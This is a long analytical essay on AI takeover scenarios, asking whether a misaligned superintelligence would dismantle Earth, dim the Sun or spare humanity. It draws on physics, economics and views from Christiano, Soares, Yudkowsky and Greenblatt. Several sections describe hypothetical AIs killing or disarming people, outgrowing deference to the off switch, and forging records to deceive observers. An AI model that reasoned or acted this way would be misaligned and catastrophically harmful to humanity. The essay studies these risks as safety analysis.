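| Mars | 13 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Venus | 54 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Earth | 63 | 6 × 10^24 |

Taking Earth apart would use about a week of the Sun's output, which would not deter an AI with a working swarm. Its decision would depend more on what it would gain. While some sunlight is still uncaptured, a kilogram of Earth would be very useful. Made into thin iron film at Mercury's distance from the Sun, it could collect, in about half an hour, the energy used to lift it, assuming Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies. Once the swarm captures all the sunlight, more collectors add nothing, and a small part of Mercury could supply enough film to reach that point.

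After that, Earth would be valuable mainly as material for computers, probes or other products. It contains nearly half of the solid matter in the planets, moons and nearer belts of small bodies, so an AI that wanted as much solid matter as possible would eventually want Earth too. An AI limited by energy might never use it.

An AI also couldn't mine Earth on a large scale while people lived on the surface. If every joule of lifting produces one joule of waste heat, the AI could lift only about 10^16 kilograms a year while keeping warming below 12 K, and would need hundreds of millions of years to remove the whole planet. Faster mining would make the surface unbearably hot long before the ground was gone. The heat limit that slows the dismantling of Mercury therefore wouldn't protect people. It would make dismantling all of Earth take thousands of years, but people would die near the beginning.

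### Whether an AI that wanted humanity to last would dim the Sun

The AI discussed so far is indifferent to people or at least willing to harm them. SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues that even an AI told to keep humanity going for as long as possible would freeze Earth's biosphere. LessWrong moderators judged the post slightly below their standard for new users, but the argument is worth examining because it describes how a goal that sounds friendly could be dangerous.

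By a common approximation, a star's brightness is proportional to its mass to the power of 3.5, so a star with half the mass is about 11 times dimmer. It has half as much fuel and burns it 11 times more slowly, so it lasts about 5.7 times longer. An AI planning for billions of years could remove half the Sun's hydrogen, keep it for later and make the remaining star last longer. SC2_Alexandros expects the AI to act early and to move people into artificial habitats, replace them with descendants who use less energy, or reduce the population.

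The general idea is sound, but the approximation is loose. The post gives the exponent for stars of 2 to 20 times the Sun's mass. For stars more like the Sun, the exponent is closer to 4, which would make the half-mass star 16 times dimmer and 8 times longer-lived. The approximation also compares different stars over their whole lives, while the Sun is already middle-aged. With an eleventh of the sunlight and no other changes, Earth's surface would cool to about −116 °C.

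The claim that the AI would act early is much weaker. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (Page, 2022) gives a mass and brightness for the Sun which imply that it radiates only about 7 parts in 10^14 of its mass each year. Hydrogen use is a fairer measure for an AI trying to save fuel, because fusion turns less than 1% of the hydrogen's mass into energy. The Sun burns about 14 parts in a trillion of its hydrogen each year, so waiting a thousand years would use up about one part in 70 million of it, a tiny loss to an AI that wants humanity to last as long as possible.

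Halving the Sun's mass would also take more than ten million years if the Sun's own light supplied the power. People could move long before then, perhaps to habitats attached to the swarm. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) describes a hypothetical sphere with people living on the outside, lit by lamps or by pipes that carry starlight through it. People might also be able to stay on Earth, because mirrors with a total area about ten times that of Earth's disc could direct enough extra light at the planet to make up for the dimming. These mirrors would be tiny compared with a Dyson swarm.

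Reducing the population would save almost no energy. Eight billion human bodies give off about 8 × 10^11 watts, roughly two parts in 10^15 of the Sun's output. SC2_Alexandros uses a figure about ten times higher, which is still negligible. Nearly all the waste is sunlight that escapes into space unused.

Star lifting could instead keep Earth habitable. Without it, the slowly brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly one to two billion years. *Lazarus Stars* calculates that removing matter from the Sun at the right rate could hold Earth's sunlight constant and add 6 to 10 billion years to the Sun's main life as a hydrogen-burning star. In the simulation in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, faster lifting keeps Earth in the habitable zone until 9.2 billion years from now, compared with 1.7 billion without lifting. Calling Earth habitable for all of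 that time is generous, since at one stage it would receive about a third less sunlight than today.

An AI could also keep Earth warm and lit without the Sun. The same paper proposes fusing hydrogen and helium from the giant planets and sending the energy to Earth as artificial sunlight from a laser array about 15 kilometres across. The fuel would last about 9 million billion years, far longer than the Sun would at half its mass. Nobody knows how to build the reactors, so the proposal is much more speculative than the arithmetic. But it seems odd to assume that an AI able to halve the Sun's mass couldn't keep one planet lit.

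Page describes a stranger way to preserve the Sun, by surrounding it with a perfect mirror. The trapped energy would make the Sun expand and its core cool, so it would burn more slowly and could last far longer. He presents this as a thought experiment and does not claim it is practical. If the mirror were inside Earth's orbit, Earth would get no sunlight, so an AI that cared only about preserving the Sun would have a reason to sacrifice Earth.

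An AI that wanted people to go on living roughly as they do now would have little reason to freeze their planet, and plenty of time to find an alternative. An AI whose only goal was for the species to survive as many years as possible would be more dangerous. A small population in a cold, efficient habitat might meet that goal better than billions of people on Earth, so the AI could have a reason to replace those billions with the smaller population even if it left the Sun unaltered.

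## What sparing Earth would cost an AI, and whether it would pay

An AI could prevent most of the damage to Earth by leaving a gap in its swarm for sunlight and moving its industry into space early. Physics largely determines how much the AI would give up by doing this, which is a tiny share of everything it could own. Whether an AI would choose to do it is a matter of judgement, and people who accept the same arithmetic disagree widely.

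### The price of sunlight

By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth has a radius *R* and blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², so its share of the light is:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and orbits 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion.

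A simple hole in the swarm would waste far more than this. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, so its rays reach us from slightly different directions. For Earth to see the whole Sun through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the hole would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across. About one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light would escape through it, and nearly all of that would miss Earth. The AI could catch most of the stray light with extra collectors farther out. It would also have to keep the hole lined up with Earth, because collectors at Mercury's distance orbit the Sun about four times a year. Each collector could turn edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun. This would take careful coordination, but it looks easy compared with running the rest of the swarm.

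Giving up Earth's rock and metal would be a much greater loss to an AI than giving up Earth's sunlight. If the AI could never leave the solar system and wanted as much solid matter as possible, sparing Earth would deprive it of nearly half the supply it could easily reach.

### The price of delay

An AI that could reach other galaxies would lose more from a delay than from a gap in its swarm, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Toby Ord calculates that a signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. That distance shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is about:

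3 × 1 / (16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10

Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. A slower spacecraft can reach fewer galaxies, but the share it loses through delay is about the same at any speed above 2% of light speed. Losing 1% would take roughly 50 million years of delay.

Three galaxies contain roughly 300 billion stars, while Earth receives less than a billionth of the output of one. An AI with intergalactic plans would therefore lose little except time by sparing Earth.

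Nobody has modelled how much time an AI would lose by sparing Earth. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by "more like a month than a year", and said that people who expect AI to advance extremely fast should think in hours or days. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. On Ord's figures, a month's delay would lose the AI about 1.5 × 10^−11 of the reachable universe, which falls within Christiano's range of one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

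These guesses could be much too low and the conclusion would still hold. People now use a large share of what an AI would start with, including the 44% of habitable land that goes to farming. But if the AI's industry doubles at a steady rate, giving up half of its starting resources puts it only one doubling behind, and giving up 99% puts it between six and seven behind. At the eight-month doubling time implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, that is a delay of about four and a half years, in which the AI would lose less than a billionth of the reachable universe. A very impatient AI would mind the wait much more.

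### Keeping Earth, keeping people or keeping copies

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt distinguishes between preserving Earth, keeping people alive in shelters and keeping only uploads, which are working copies of people's minds on computers. He thinks preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Shelters would use a smaller share than that, and uploads might use around a trillionth.

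Housing people in shelters would require the AI to give up less than sparing Earth would, mainly because its factories could ruin the surface. Lamps to grow food for eight billion people would use only two parts in 10^13 of the Sun's output, or about 1/2,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

An AI that cared only slightly about people would have a reason to choose whichever option satisfied it with the fewest resources. That might be uploading people, which many would regard as dying and being replaced. Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. The fact that survival would take few resources is less comforting if few people would choose that form of survival.

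In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives another reason an AI might not spare people: those who have built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what it takes to feed that person. The commenter is probably right if the AI already has robots everywhere, but while it is still weak, guarding billions of people could be a serious burden.

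### Why a low price is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that reaches Earth to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky was writing, and $77 is the same fraction of that as Earth's fraction of the Sun's light. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but being rich isn't enough to make him do it.

Yudkowsky points out that an AI with a gap in its swarm has slightly less energy for everything it wants, so an AI with no interest in anything on Earth has no reason to leave one. He is answering people who want AI to advance faster and who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Random generosity wouldn't save Earth either. Arnault could give away $77 about 2.2 billion times before he ran out of money, but there are far more than 2.2 billion things he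 could spend it on, so any one of them would probably get nothing.

This refutes the claim that abundance by itself would protect people, a claim that also fails in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of a universe divided into regions. It does not show that an AI with some small interest in human survival would refuse to spare Earth. Yudkowsky makes the same point: Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, and whether he wants it matters far more than how rich he is. Yudkowsky also thinks that developers don't know how to give an AI an interest in human survival, but that claim needs a separate argument.

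### Whether an AI would care slightly

Christiano thinks this separate claim is the real disagreement. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says most societies would spend far more than that on many minor aims, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods that few people believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to form messily too, in a system that has dealt with people and knows they created it. He could accept odds as low as 50% that such a system would care about people a little, but not as low as 10%.

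Current training gives this some support. Language models learn from human writing, which contains much concern for other people, and developers then train them to be considerate. But if an AI has taken over against its developers' wishes, its training has already gone badly wrong.

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans is nearly as hard as aligning it fully, because that care would have to survive as the AI became more capable and thought more about what it wanted. Yudkowsky's view is similar. As Christiano summarises it in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, human kindness depends on so many accidents of our history that aliens would probably lack it, and machine learning would essentially never reproduce it.

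Even if an AI did care, it might care about something other than the humans who already exist. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would have some interest in "something kinda like humans", but he expects it to satisfy that interest by building an improved imitation of us. Similarly, people who love wild places might, if they had the power, redesign nature so that animals no longer suffered, and the animals alive today would not recognise the result.

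Christiano replies in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that people care about more than having attractive cow-shaped objects around. They also care a little about what actual cows want, even though cows are powerless. That seems true, and some people even campaign on cows' behalf, but most don't care enough to give up beef. People's care for the powerless seems real but easily outweighed by other desires, so similar care from an AI would protect us only if sparing us remained as small a sacrifice as Christiano thinks.

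Hostile preferences also matter more when sparing people takes few resources. If it takes a trillionth of an AI's resources, a slight preference for or against keeping people could decide whether they survive.

### When slight care runs out

How small the loss from sparing Earth looks depends on whether the AI measures it as a share of the total or as an absolute amount. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. This AI would not kill eight billion people to gain the Sun, because it would lose eight billion and gain a thousand. The commenter expects it would also slow its expansion to keep people alive.

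With Ord's figures, however, the AI would hardly slow down. It would lose about 300 billion stars by waiting a year, and it values those stars as much as 3 × 10^14 human lives. Eight billion lives are less than a thirty-thousandth of that, so it would wait only about 14 minutes to save them. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person as much as about three stars.

An AI that cared about human survival might set aside a fixed share of its resources for it, or might give up no more than a fixed amount per life. The two would lead to very different behavior, since even a ten-billionth of its resources would cover half a year. Christiano and Greenblatt both express what sparing humans would take as a share of the AI's resources, and their case is much stronger if the AI would set aside a fixed share. People often give to charity in roughly that way, but it is unclear which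 pattern training would produce.

An AI that cared slightly about people might also fail to keep them alive if it decided on each of their needs separately. People need light, air, water, food and bearable temperatures all at once, so the AI might provide four of these and still kill everyone. A sensible AI would weigh the needs together, but Greenblatt points out that human organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. He thinks AIs might manage better, and considers it plausible but unlikely that they would want to save people and never get round to it.

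The AI and any successors would also have to keep caring about people. If there were a 1% chance each century that they stopped, the chance that they still cared after 10,000 years would be only 37%. This risk matters more for humanity's long-term future than for anyone alive now.

### What trade would and wouldn't do

An AI that did not care about people might still find them useful as trading partners. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, a principle called comparative advantage.

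Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 chip designs or 100 tonnes of steel in an hour, while a person can produce one design or one tonne of steel. The AI gives up ten designs for each tonne of steel it makes, and the person gives up only one. If the person trades steel to the AI for five designs a tonne, both do better than they would alone.

The principle assumes that both parties survive and keep what they own. It does not imply that a worker is worth more to the AI than the resources that keep the worker alive. Growing one person's food under lamps would take about 10,000 watts of light, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. If the AI could run minds as efficiently as a brain, the same power would support 500 of them. Trade would protect the person only if the AI valued their work more than the work of 500 minds designed for the job. Present computer chips are much less efficient than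 brains, so people might remain competitive for a while.

The economist Garett Jones has suggested that a superintelligence might trade with humans instead of destroying them, since powerful countries and companies today usually trade with weaker ones. *AGI and War* replies that most of the value in a modern economy comes from people, so a conqueror who kills them destroys most of what there is to gain. Once machines can do the work, the main things worth taking are land and raw materials, which a conqueror can seize without keeping anyone alive. Something similar happened to horses when cars arrived. Soares notes that their numbers fell sharply, and that those that remain are mostly there because people like them.

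### Bargaining with an AI that could win

Besides their work, people might be able to offer an AI peace. Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI startup Mechanize, argues that war usually leaves the parties worse off than a settlement would, so a misaligned AI would probably prefer to negotiate. It could also grow rich lawfully, without the risks of an attempted takeover. He puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, if AI transforms the economy this century.

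Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, tests this idea with a standard model from the study of war. Two sides are dividing a pot of resources. If they fight, side A wins everything with probability *p*, but the war destroys a share *d* of the pot. Side A therefore expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and side B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both prefer peace if A's share of the pot is between these limits:

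*p*(1 − *d*) < A's share < 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute, any deal that gives A between 40% and 60% is better for both than war. The range of such deals is as wide as the share that war would destroy.

That last fact is bad news for people facing a superintelligence. If the AI is certain to win a war, it has no reason to give them more than it would lose by fighting. A war that destroyed a millionth of the resources at stake would give people enough bargaining power to keep their sunlight. But Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and be almost sure that humanity would never seriously inconvenience it. If he is right, avoiding a war would not be reason enough for the AI to leave Earth its sunlight.

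Goldstein mostly considers AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. He says the models of conflict he uses don't apply to AIs that are far stronger, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills. Even when the two sides are about equally powerful, he finds several ways peace could fail.

The sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the pot and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then demands at least 56% of the pot (70% of the remaining 80%), so no deal can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and people may refuse to believe that an AI is a serious opponent.

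Another problem is that people have little reason to believe an AI's promise to keep today's terms once it grows stronger. Suppose the sides are evenly matched now, but people expect that next year the AI would have a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1% of the pot. People could then get at most about 2% in a settlement. They might attack now to avoid being at the AI's mercy later, and the AI might foresee this and strike first.

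A war might be hard to limit once it began. Human armies can sometimes agree to spare cities and civilians because both sides have them, but an AI might have neither. Goldstein suggests capping how fast AI capabilities grow, giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, and perhaps giving them a territory such as Antarctica. These measures might make the period before superintelligence safer, but they would protect people afterwards only if something still held the AI to the agreement, such as its own goals or a device that would destroy something it valued.

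### Payment from elsewhere

Someone other than humanity might reward an AI for sparing Earth. Greenblatt suggests in his notes for Redwood Research that the AI could later meet aliens who care about human survival and would compensate it for keeping people alive. He also considers beings that the AI could never meet. Some philosophers think that two agents who can predict each other's reasoning could in effect bargain without any contact. They call this acausal trade. A related idea is that an agent should cooperate with distant agents who think like it does, because its own choice is evidence about theirs.

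The AI would lose so little by sparing Earth that very few other civilisations would need to compensate it. Suppose that other civilisations have as much in total as the AI does, and that one in a million of them would give 0.01% of its resources to save the people on a planet like ours. Together they could offer 10^−10 of the AI's resources, about six times what it would lose from a month's delay. But they might have many planets to save. If there were 100 such AIs for every such group of civilisations, each AI would receive only 10^−12 of its resources, which is less than it would lose from the delay.

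The commenter on Greenblatt's notes who proposed the hypothetical AI with a price for each death asks why kind aliens would spend resources on saving these particular humans when they could use the same resources to create a trillion happy beings elsewhere. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains to sell to aliens, but says arguments about cooperation with distant agents have always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. Christiano takes those arguments more seriously, and thinks people's willingness to give up resources for their own survival could matter here too.

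All of this is speculative. It assumes that the AI expects buyers to exist, cares about what they offer, and accepts that unusual ways of trading work. Buyers might also be content with stored brain scans, so a trade could succeed without leaving anyone alive on Earth.

### How a race could raise the price

Delay makes little difference to an AI with no rivals, because it loses only the galaxies that move out of reach while it waits. An AI with rivals also loses whatever they take first.

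Suppose two equal AIs double their industry every month and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one pauses to protect people while the other carries on, its loss is very different from what an AI on its own would lose by pausing.

| Length of pause | Loss to an AI on its own (share of the reachable universe) | Loss to one of two equal rivals (share of everything they divide) |
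| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 5 × 10^−13 | 0.6% |
| 1 week | 3.5 × 10^−12 | 4% |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10^−11 | 17% |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10^−10 | nearly all of its half |

The rival loses about ten billion times as much from a month's pause. If the AIs were at war, the slower one might lose everything. An AI that cared only slightly about people would not spare them then, and even one that cared fairly strongly might not.

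Both AIs would do better if they agreed to slow down together, since neither would then fall behind the other. *Freeing Thucydides* explains why human states so often fail to make such agreements. All countries could save money by disarming, but the first to disarm would be defenceless if its neighbours broke their promises. Superintelligences might find it easier to agree if they could inspect one another's workings or jointly build a new AI to enforce the agreement. Nobody knows whether either method would work between AIs that were trying to deceive each other.

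An agreement between AIs would protect people only if at least one of the AIs asked for their protection. Otherwise, the AIs could divide the solar system peacefully and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

Soares is less worried than Christiano about long struggles between AIs over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. Such an AI would have the most time to spare for people if it cared about them at all, even though a single dominant AI is often treated as the worst case.

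### How many people might die

Several writers have put numbers on all this. The numbers are personal judgements, and no data or model stands behind them.

Greenblatt gives the most detailed breakdown in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. If misaligned AIs take over, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that everyone dies within 300 years as a result. Including the cases where some people survive, he expects about 50% of people to die. He considers three causes:

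- Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of the extinction risk and kills about 30% of people on average.
- The takeover itself might kill many people, because killing them could help the AIs win or stay in power. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
- The AIs might actively want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to death. He gives this about an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone.

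His earlier estimates were higher. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people, then later lowered it to about 20%. Christiano has put the chance that a takeover kills billions at around 50%.

Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. Overall, he gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo. He gives an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

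Levin doesn't explain how he gets from these figures to 89%, but the arithmetic works if only the first two groups count as takeovers and about half of people die in the second. That would exclude takeovers in which hardly anyone died. Greenblatt includes them, so the gap between 50% and 89% may partly come from what each counts as a takeover. They also disagree about the effect of human resistance. Levin thinks it would push an AI towards killing everyone, while Greenblatt gives more weight to AIs that could win without much killing and would accept a small loss to keep people alive.

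Greenblatt's result depends heavily on AIs' willingness to give something up to spare people. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or because of payment from others, and about an 85% chance that such a motive would be enough. Together, these estimates imply about a 28% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity, which he lowers to 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. The commenter who imagined the AI with a price for each death puts the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10% to 15%. Changing only that estimate raises the 28% to about 90%.

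## Whether irreversible steps would make an AI wait

An AI with no present use for people might still hesitate to kill them, because it could later find out that it wanted them after all. It would have this reason for restraint even if it didn't care about people now and nobody paid it to spare them, as long as it was unsure of something that affects Earth's value to it and expected to learn more. A simple model gives the strength of this reason for a given amount of doubt, but how much doubt a superintelligence would have is a matter of judgement.

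### What counts as irreversible

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. A more useful test is whether the AI could later restore what it had destroyed, at a price it would accept. Three steps come close to failing that test:

- Killing humanity would be permanent unless the AI had kept records. With full brain scans and genomes, it could later make copies of people or raise new ones, though many people wouldn't count that as survival.
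- Dismantling Earth would leave all the atoms in existence, so the AI could assemble another planet of the same mass. It could not recover any species, fossil or city that it had failed to record.
- Launching replicating probes would be hard to take back. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a recall signal sent a year after launch would reach a probe travelling at 80% of light speed five years after launch, and one travelling at 99% after a hundred years. The recall works only if the probe and all its copies still obey it, and an AI worried about sabotage might not want probes that a signal could switch off.

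Waiting also causes permanent losses, because the Sun keeps burning hydrogen and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. So the AI couldn't avoid irreversible loss by waiting, and would have to weigh the losses from waiting against those from acting.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the relevant version in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the development of wilderness as their example. Economists often call it "quasi-option value" because "option value" also refers to a different quantity that depends on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value exists even for an agent that is indifferent to risk, so an AI that maximises expected utility would take it into account.

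OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner can wait to find out whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Preserving it is then worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it is worth 140 either way. If both findings are equally likely, promising today to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230 on average, because the owner can clear the forest if it doesn't contain the valuable information.

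The gain from waiting comes entirely from what the owner learns. According to the OECD chapter, delay achieves nothing if the uncertainty will stay the same.

How the information arrives also matters. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. An AI might instead learn mainly by building. If it needed bigger computers or a survey of other stars to find out whether Earth mattered, its caution about Earth would be a reason to expand everywhere else as fast as possible.

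### A model of the AI's choice

Suppose that using Earth's matter now is worth 1 to the AI. With probability *p*, it will later learn that an intact Earth, with its people, is worth *L*, which is more than 1. Otherwise it will use the matter then, having lost a fraction δ of the value by waiting. The expected value of waiting is:

*pL* + (1 − *p*)(1 − δ)

This is greater than 1, the value of going ahead now, when:

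*p*(*L* − 1) > δ(1 − *p*)

A patient AI that could use Earth's matter for 10 billion years, and would need 1,000 years to settle its doubts, would lose one ten-millionth of the value by waiting (δ). A one-in-five-million chance (*p*) that an intact Earth is worth twice as much as its matter would be enough to make it wait. An AI that valued each year at 99% of the year before would lose about 10% of the value by waiting ten years, so it would need *p* to be about 9%.

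The result changes if the whole expansion has to wait because it starts from Earth. The AI then loses galaxies as well, whatever it learns by waiting. If *C* is that loss, measured in Earths, waiting is better only when *p*(*L* − 1) is greater than *C*. A year's delay puts roughly 300 billion stars out of reach. If each has as much useful matter around it as Earth contains, *C* is about 300 billion.

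| What waits | Length of wait | Loss from waiting (in Earths) | What an intact Earth must be worth (in Earths) if *p* is one in a thousand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth's matter, patient AI | 1,000 years | 0.0000001 | 1.0001 |
| Earth's matter, AI that discounts by 1% a year | 10 years | 0.1 | about 97 |
| The whole expansion | 1 month | 25 billion | 25 trillion |
| The whole expansion | 1 year | 300 billion | 300 trillion |

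The reachable universe would contain about 2 × 10^21 Earths by the same count, so 300 trillion is less than a five-millionth of the total. An AI could still accept the delay if it set aside a share of its resources for things it might turn out to value, but not if it valued Earth as just one planet among many.

Option value gives a patient AI a strong reason to avoid an irreversible choice about Earth. It could move its first machines into space and expand from there, leaving Earth's rock alone for a thousand years. But the greatest danger to people comes earlier, from the heat of industry on the ground, and option value gives the AI much less reason to hold back its factories in the first ten years.

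People could also make waiting more dangerous for the AI. Soares worries that they might build a second superintelligence. Suppose that leaving them alive created a one-in-a-trillion chance of a rival that took half of everything. The AI's expected loss would be about a billion Earths. It could disarm people instead of killing them, but it would have to reduce the chance of a rival to about one in 10^21 to bring the expected loss below one Earth. No safeguard is that reliable, and killing everyone might not be either, since a few people could survive in hiding. Still, an AI that reasoned this way would need a stronger reason to spare people than a slight doubt about whether Earth was worth two planets or one.

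### Doubt about its own goals

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described the off-switch game, in which a robot's doubt about its goals makes it willing to let a person stop it. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a person choose between allowing the plan and pressing the off switch. It wants only what the person wants but, unlike the person, isn't sure what that is.

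Let *U* be the plan's value to the person. Switching off is worth 0, and carrying out the plan has expected value E[*U*]. Leaving the decision to the person, who stops the plan whenever *U* is negative, has expected value E[max(*U*, 0)]. This can't be less than either alternative, and it is greater than both whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in the forest example, with the person as the source of information.

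Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6. If the robot then studies the person and becomes 99.9% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.98 and deferring is worth 9.99, so it gains almost nothing from deferring.

If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can do better by not asking. When the person decides wrongly 5% of the time, deferring is worth 5.5 to the unsure robot and 9.49 to the confident one, so the confident robot goes ahead. In this version of the game, the robot defers only while it is more likely than the person to be wrong.

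An AI that defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want can learn all it can from their behaviour and then stop deferring. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It may be harmless if the AI has learned correctly. But if its designers left the right goal out of those it considers possible, more evidence will make it confident in a wrong one, and it will ignore the off switch when people need it. A superintelligence would probably learn quickly, so its deference might end before it had built much.

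The game also assumes an AI that wants to satisfy human preferences. A paperclip maximiser has no doubts about its goal for a person to resolve. A misaligned AI with muddled motives is a more promising case, because it may expect its idea of a good outcome to change as it thinks. It would then have some reason to keep rare things it couldn't replace, such as life on Earth, the only life known.

An AI might be satisfied with a record of people instead of keeping them alive. In the laboratory, DNA has stored about 215 million gigabytes per gram. If a full brain scan needed a billion gigabytes, which is a guess, scans of eight billion people would weigh about 37,000 tonnes, or 6 × 10^−18 of Earth's mass. An AI that wanted to understand human preferences could question copies made from those scans much faster than it could question living people. It would need to keep the living people only if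 it might turn out to value their welfare.

Whether people count as a danger to the AI also depends on how sure it is of its goal. A person with an off switch is useful to it while it has doubts about that goal that people can resolve, but can only get in its way once it is sure.

### Doubt about whether aliens will judge it

An AI that expected to live for billions of years might meet aliens, and they might want to know what happened to the species that built it. If it had killed its makers once they were powerless, it might do the same to any partner that became weak, so the aliens could use its treatment of humans to judge whether to trust it.

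Nobody knows how likely such a meeting is. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that there would be about a 50% chance of aliens eventually settling our part of the universe if Earth produced no further civilisation. His guess is compatible with the fact that we have seen no sign of aliens, but Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's estimates of how likely we are to be alone would also allow a far lower figure.

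To keep Earth for the aliens' sake, the AI would have to leave its matter unused for a long time. In Hanson and colleagues' model, the meeting is 200 million to 2 billion years away. If the AI left Earth alone for one billion of the ten billion years in which it could use the matter, it would lose about 10% of the matter's value (δ). If an intact Earth were worth twice as much as its matter, the AI would need about a 9% chance of meeting aliens who cared about an intact Earth to justify waiting. A stored record would keep much of the same option open and use almost no resources.

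The AI would also control most of the evidence. From far away, an enclosed Sun would look nearly the same whether or not the swarm had a gap for Earth. The AI could forge records showing that it had treated humans better than it did, or grow people from its records shortly before aliens arrived. Careful aliens would expect this and might insist on inspecting the AI's workings, from which they could learn more about its future conduct than from living humans. This doubt therefore gives the AI a clear reason to keep good records but only a weak reason to keep anybody alive.

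Aliens who cared about people could also put them at risk. In its notes on how many people might die, Redwood Research mentions that an AI might harm humans to threaten someone who wanted them safe, and that the results could be worse than death. Other aliens might think badly of an AI for wasting resources on its makers. These possibilities partly cancel, and the model should include their net effect.

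People would be a greater danger over a wait this long, because small risks accumulate. A one-in-a-billion chance each year of humans causing serious trouble adds up to a 63% chance over a billion years. If the AI did keep people, it would probably keep them under very close control.

### Doubt about whether the world is real

Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, starts from how much computing an advanced civilisation could do. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, gives the usual figures. All the human thought in history took around 10^36 operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 a second, enough to repeat that thought a million times over. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to build such computers, almost none choose to simulate people like us, or we are almost certainly living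 in a simulation.

A new superintelligence might take the third possibility, that it is being watched, more seriously than most people do. Later civilisations might run simulations to study the moment when an AI could first seize power, or its developers might have faked the opportunity to see what it would do. If it is being watched, killing everyone could make it fail the test.

A simulator could exploit this doubt on purpose by creating many AIs in this position and rewarding those that spared people. Suppose the AI puts the chance that it is in such a simulation at *s*, the reward is a share *r* of everything it could gain in reality, and sparing people in reality would lose it a share *c*. Sparing them is better when:

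*sr* > (1 − *s*)*c*

If *c*, the loss from a month's delay, is 1.5 × 10^−11 and *s* is 1%, the reward only has to be about 1.5 billionths of what the AI could gain in reality.

There are good reasons to doubt this would work. An AI that wants real paperclips gets nothing from simulated ones, so it might reason that its choices matter only if its world is real, and act as if it is. The simulator could promise to make real paperclips, but the AI would have to guess both that the promise existed and what the simulator wanted. Some simulators might reward mercy and others ruthlessness, and an AI with no evidence about which kind was more common would have no reason to favour either.

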